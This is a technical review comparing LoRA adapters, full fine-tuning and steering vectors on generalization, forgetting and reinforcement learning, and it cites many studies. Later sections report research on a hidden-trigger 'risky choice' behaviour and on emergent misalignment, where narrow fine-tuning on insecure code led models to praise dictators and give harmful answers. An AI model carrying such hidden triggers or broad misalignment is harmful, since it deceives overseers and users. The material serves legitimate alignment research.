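Reducing a LoRA's rank directly reduces its capacity, because the rank limits how complicated its change to a weight matrix can be. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) derives a worst-case limit on the gap between training and test performance, and this limit grows with the square root of the rank. In the paper's image classification experiments, the gap generally grew with rank, but more slowly than the limit. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse test performance, since a higher rank can also fit the training data better. The experiments also tested only on images from the same datasets as the training images.

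*MS-MFAD* (2026) tested several ranks on detecting attempts to fool face recognition, for example with a photograph. Rank made little difference on data like the training data. On a new dataset, the share of attacks that the model missed rose as the rank increased from 8 to 32, then fell at a higher rank. Rank 8 did best there, but its error rate was still high. This is only weak support for low ranks, because it comes from one image task and the error didn't rise steadily with rank.

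### What LoRA forgets

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it could do before. This forgetting is a failure on data unlike the training set, but it differs from a failure of the new behavior to transfer, and an adapter that learned nothing would not cause it.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or a smaller set of instructions with answers. They measured learning with programming problems or GSM8K, and forgetting of old skills with three benchmarks of common sense and science. The table shows each method's best score on the new skill and its average on the old skills after long training. LoRA has rank 256 unless the table gives another rank.

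| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | Old skills, full fine-tuning | Old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Math, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Math, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA preserved old skills much better than full fine-tuning after training on code, but only slightly better after training on mathematics. It learned much less than full fine-tuning from raw text. When trained on coding instructions, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256, but ranks 16 and 64 reached only 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes through the data. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more, so a developer can balance the two by choosing the rank. LoRA also reduced forgetting more than the common regularization methods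 weight decay and dropout did.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns the new task equally well. They traced the exceptions to "intruder dimensions". Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the original directions, while LoRA often adds intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions that resemble none of the originals.

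To test whether these new directions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In one Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its size. This cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

Large learning rates produced more of these directions, and LoRA then caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. LoRA also caused more forgetting when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The lowest ranks did worst. Limiting the capacity of each update therefore doesn't guarantee that a series of updates will do little damage.

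*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT, a similar model. After training on several tasks in turn, average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still had the higher final accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it must have learned much more initially. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is hard to tell why their results on forgetting conflict.

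A penalty can reduce forgetting in LoRA without lowering the rank. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA lost substantial accuracy on the model's original tasks. Penalizing changes that would harm those tasks recovered about 4 percentage points, with similar accuracy on the new task. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but slowed or limited learning.

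### The comparisons side by side

| Methods compared | Training data | Change in the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA vector and fine-tuning of one layer | Multiple-choice questions on sycophancy | Free-text answers | Vector increased sycophancy more; both reduced it to 1–2% |
| Prompting, vectors, LoReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | 144 examples per concept | New instructions | Prompting best, then LoReFT; vectors last |
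| Steering vector and weight difference | Answers to simple questions | New formats and topics | Weight difference often transferred further |
| Prompting, CAA vector and LoRA (Manev) | Factual preferences | Cultural choices | Only prompting transferred |
| Vectors and LoRA (Xu and colleagues) | Three datasets | Held-out examples | Vectors more predictable on average; LoRA ahead in 7 of 12 comparisons |
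| Prompting, vectors and LoReFT (Yang and colleagues) | English concept examples | Four other languages | Prompting kept all of its gain, LoReFT 79%, vectors 46–57% |
| LoRA at several ranks (*MS-MFAD*) | Face recognition attacks | New dataset | Rank 8 relatively best |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning (Biderman and colleagues) | Code or mathematics | Earlier skills | LoRA forgot less, mainly after code |
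| LoRA and full fine-tuning (Shuttleworth and colleagues) | Six tasks in turn | Earlier tasks | LoRA forgot more |

None of these studies compares every method in the table on the same shift. Yang and colleagues come closest, comparing 23 methods that include prompting, several kinds of vector, LoReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning. However, they test only one shift, a change of language, leave out weight differences, and cover full fine-tuning on just 20 of their 500 concepts.

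## When can one fixed vector replace fine-tuning?

A fixed vector can replace fine-tuning when the model already has the ability or tendency a developer wants, and the vector only has to make the model more likely to show it. In several studies, fine-tuning itself did little more than that. A vector does worse when the model has to learn something it can't yet do, or when different inputs need different changes and the later layers don't produce those changes from the same vector.

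### When a rank-1 LoRA acts like a vector

At rank 1, LoRA's two matrices shrink to two vectors, a and b. The adapter adds

b × (a·x)

to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input.

The strength a·x depends on the input, but it can be nearly constant because language models often have a few directions in which activations are very large and hardly vary. Suppose one entry of x averages 50, with a standard deviation of 3. If a is 1/50 for that entry and zero elsewhere, a·x averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The adapter then adds between 0.88b and 1.12b for about 95% of tokens, which is nearly the same as adding the fixed vector b.

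The same adapter could instead learn to act only on certain inputs. Suppose a second entry averages 1 in medical texts and −1 in other texts. If a has weights of 0.01 on the large entry and 0.5 on the second, a·x averages 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in medical texts and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in others. A steering vector at the same layer would shift the activations equally in both.

In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained rank-4 LoRAs to label each token of a summary as correct or corrupted, then dropped the labelling step and had the adapted models write summaries. The LoRAs' effect depended on the input, because the A matrix had learned to separate factual tokens from false ones and its output controlled how far the model's activations moved along the directions in B. On 11 datasets unlike the training data, these models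 were more factual on average than models trained with other objectives. But every method used a LoRA of the same rank, so the gain came from the training objective and doesn't show that an input-dependent change beats a fixed one.

### Changes that no fixed vector can make

Each layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP, which processes every token separately. The layer adds the MLP's output, F(x), to the MLP's input, x, so the result is x + F(x). Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, compare the changes that steering and weight updates can make to this sum. A later paper with more co-authors, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, gives a simple example in which F(x) equals x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. With some numbers filled in:

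| Input x | Original output, x + F(x) | Goal 1: double F(x) only | Goal 2: double the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Goal 1 requires adding 0, 1 and 2 to the three outputs, so adding the same number to all three fails. Fine-tuning can reach the goal by doubling the weight on F(x). An edit that multiplies the output and adds a constant, as LoReFT can, also fails, because producing the right outputs for both positive inputs requires multiplying by 1.5, which turns −2 into −3 when it should stay unchanged.

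The result is reversed for Goal 2, which is to turn −2 into −4. Changing the weight on F(x) can't do this because F(−2) is zero, but multiplying the output by 2 can. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of change together raised performance by up to 3.8% over either alone, provided that a constraint kept the two from learning the same thing.

Adila and Cooper also examined the exact shifts that would turn a model's activations into those of its fine-tuned version. These shifts lay close to a small number of directions. When they replaced the shifts with the best linear function of the activation, however, the steered model matched the fine-tuned one no better than ReFT did. Even if a fine-tune uses few directions, the rule for when it uses each one can be complicated.

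*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* describes a toy classification problem where adding a fixed vector is not enough and a shift that depends linearly on the activation does better. On easy tasks, where this extra flexibility isn't needed, the input-dependent shift required more data than a fixed vector.

All these limits apply at the point where a developer adds the vector. The later layers are nonlinear, so a steered model can do more than one would expect from the table.

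### Fine-tunes that mostly learned one direction

Fine-tuned models sometimes draw conclusions that no training example contains. In one case, researchers trained a model to pick the risky option in made-up scenarios, without ever labelling it as risky. The model then described itself as risk-seeking. This is called out-of-context reasoning, and Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

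- **Risky or safe choices.** The test is whether the model describes its own preference correctly.
- **Functions.** The model predicts the outputs of a function such as 3x + 2, known only by a codename. The test asks it to describe the function.
- **Locations.** The model learns distances and directions from a city known only by a codename, and the test asks which city it is.
- **Risky choices with a trigger.** The model chooses riskily only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The test asks whether it has such a hidden behavior.

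A LoRA on a single layer usually matched or beat LoRAs on every layer in the tests. On functions and locations, adapting every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The choice of layer also mattered. The best layer was 22 for risky choices, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2.

Wang and colleagues then recorded what each single-layer LoRA added to the activations of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. On every task without a trigger, almost every pair of additions had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The LoRA was therefore adding multiples of one direction, even on the unrelated text. This measurement ignores sign and length, so by itself it doesn't show that the LoRA added that direction with constant strength.

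As a stronger test, Wang and colleagues replaced the LoRA with a constant steering vector, the average of the directions the LoRA had added. On the function task, this vector also produced out-of-context reasoning and matched the LoRA at early layers, but its results varied more and it generalized less well overall.

Vectors trained from scratch did better. They matched or beat the LoRAs on the test for every task without a trigger. Retraining with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. Many different vectors can therefore have the same effect.

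The researchers made the function and location tasks easier by adding the vector only at the codename, so training didn't have to determine where the vector should take effect. It only had to find a vector that made the codename stand for something the model already knew, such as Tokyo.

### How a constant vector can respond to a trigger

With a fixed vector that Wang and colleagues always added at the last token, the model learned the trigger task almost perfectly. On new examples of the training task, it chose riskily with the trigger and safely without it. This is surprising because the same vector had to produce different behavior depending on the prompt.

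A fixed vector can probably make a model's behavior depend on a trigger by changing its attention. The model compares a query computed at the last token with a key at each earlier token, and this determines how much information it takes from each. A fixed vector can change the query so that the last token takes more information from the trigger, if there is one. Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the original queries in every layer from the steered one onward, and the trigger stopped working. They regard the evidence as preliminary.

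The vector failed the actual test, which asked the model to report that it had a trigger, and scored below the unmodified model. LoRA failed too, so the result shows only that neither method gave the model usable knowledge of its own conditional behavior, not that the task needs more than a vector.

### Reinforcement learning often acts like a push

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own outputs, so it favors things the model can already do at least occasionally. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning matched the math performance of fully fine-tuned models. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills learned in pretraining, but cautions that other tasks and model sizes may need more capacity than vectors have.

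The most detailed evidence comes from models that generate images and video. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied eight models that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning. They froze the original version of each model and added trained vectors to the outputs of its layers. The vectors could differ between layers and stages of generation but were the same for every prompt. For the image model SD3.5-M, the vectors contained 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning.

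Meral and colleagues fitted the vectors to imitate the improved model's predictions, without using the reward. They also tried simply averaging the differences between the two models' activations. The table shows how much of the gain in reward each kind of vector recovered on test prompts:

| Original model | What the reward measured | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61% | 91% |
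| SD3.5-M, no penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference | 71% | 95% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct written text | 22% | 94% |
| SD3.5-M | Requested objects and arrangement | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (LoRA) | 65% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (all weights) | 79% | 96% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59% | 112% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based tasks | 61% | 90% |

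The vectors also worked on hard prompts. Meral and colleagues selected prompts for objects and arrangements that SD3.5-M had failed all three times it tried. On a fourth attempt, the model succeeded 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that rate, and the vectors recovered 98% of the increase. As a side effect, both the vectors and the fine-tuned weights made images for the same prompt about half as varied as the original model's.

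Reinforcement learning applied directly to the vectors, starting from zero, produced slightly larger gains than training LoRAs did (104% of the LoRA gain for human preference and 105% for written text). The fitted vectors therefore missed some of the gain on these two rewards because of how they were fitted, not because a constant shift is too limited.

A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, fitted on the same data, had no detectable advantage over them on SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev or Wan2.2. On Wan2.1 it did clearly worse, recovering 70% of the gain while the vectors recovered 112%. The test prompts mostly resembled the training prompts, so these results provide little evidence about larger shifts in the data.

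It may seem odd that one constant could help a model write whatever words a user asks for. In SD3.5-M, most of the effect passes through attention from the image to the prompt. Suppose part of an image gives a share m of its attention to the prompt's text and the rest to other parts of the image. In a simplified case, adding the same vector δ to every text key changes the share to m′, where

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ/√d)

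Here q is the query for that part of the image, and d is the length of the query. If m is 0.20 and the exponent is 1, the share rises to 0.40. For another part whose query makes the exponent −1, it falls to 0.08. The same vector therefore has different effects in different parts of the image, depending on the frozen model's queries. When Meral and colleagues computed the image's attention using the unsteered model's version of the text, only 21% of the gain in written text and 11% of the gain in human preference remained.

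### Averaging a fine-tune is not the same as training a vector

The averaged vectors in the table performed much worse than the fitted ones, especially for written text and requested objects. An average reproduces the typical change in activations, which may not be the change that matters for behavior. For written text, the part of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the averaged ones kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain.

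In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) also derived vectors from LoRAs by averaging. They calculated how each activation begins to change as the LoRA's strength rises from zero, then averaged this change over many prompts. The LoRAs made three small models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points, in archaic language, or in a combination of these styles. Responses showed a requested style 43% of the time with the vectors, compared with 78% with the LoRAs. For analogies, the rates were 20% and 74%.

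That comparison puts the vectors at a disadvantage, because they acted at one layer while the LoRAs acted at every layer. The derived vectors still did better than ordinary contrastive vectors, which reached 27%. A trained vector might do much better than an averaged one, so a poor result from an averaged vector is weak evidence that a behavior needs a LoRA.

### Why narrow training can have broad effects

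A change that applies to every input generalizes widely, even when the developer doesn't want it to. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in general. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs even with a single rank-1 adapter.

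The broad change seems to be easier to learn than the narrow one. Soligo and others reached this conclusion by measuring how efficient and stable the two solutions are, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, but found no clear case of a run that learned the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They varied only the schedule, on one model and one dataset.

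The rank-1 example suggests a reason. To give bad advice only about medicine, the adapter has to learn a strength of 1 on medical texts and 0 on all others. If every training example is medical, a strength of 1 on all texts fits the data just as well and doesn't require the adapter to detect medical texts.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found evidence of such a constant shift in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text like its training data, even in reply to unrelated prompts. Removing the shift made three models worse at predicting their training data but two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect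 from overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the shift, but sometimes the model also learned the intended content less well.

Steering vectors can also reproduce the broad change in behavior. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the resulting change in activations over 6,000 programming prompts. When they added three times this average to the original model, it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested. It did so more often than the fine-tuned model and with less stray code. Averaging seems to have kept the general tendency to give harmful answers and lost some of the content specific to code. But the comparison of rates is uneven because they tripled the shift, and the tests used openly harmful requests, so they partly measure a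 loss of refusals.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, traced the broad change to something already present in the model. Nadaf compared the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when a prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the same speaker as careful. The differences gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf fixed before any harmful fine-tuning:

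| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Same, with the directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, directions added at high strength | 45.4% |

Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it didn't separate the broad change from the narrow one. Removing them after fine-tuning worked less well, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment.

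Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has broad effects and how robust those effects are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misalignment depended heavily on minor features of the training data. Most of the almost immediate improvement that a few good examples seemed to produce came from a difference in response length.

Broad generalization helps a model apply "be cautious" to unfamiliar situations, but it also makes a narrow mistake dangerous. Developers can't tell a broad change from a narrow one by testing on new examples of the training task, because both pass.

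### Dispositions, rules and new content

Vectors fell short most clearly when training taught a model something new. Meral and colleagues tested LoRAs trained with other developers' methods to teach image models particular subjects from example pictures. For six fictional people, vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. The original model had no representation of those faces for a vector to strengthen.

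However, content that looks new may already be in the model. The codename for Tokyo was new to Gemma, but the model already contained a lot of information about the city. SD3.5-M often misspelled the words in its images, but it could evidently render them correctly when steered. A vector was enough in both cases because the frozen model supplied the content.

Conditional rules are harder to classify. A fixed vector can produce a conditional behavior if later layers already detect the condition and can act on it, as with the trigger for risky choices. Otherwise, the method itself has to make the distinction. A LoRA or a gated vector can learn to do this, but only from training data that includes both cases where the behavior should change and cases where it should stay the same.
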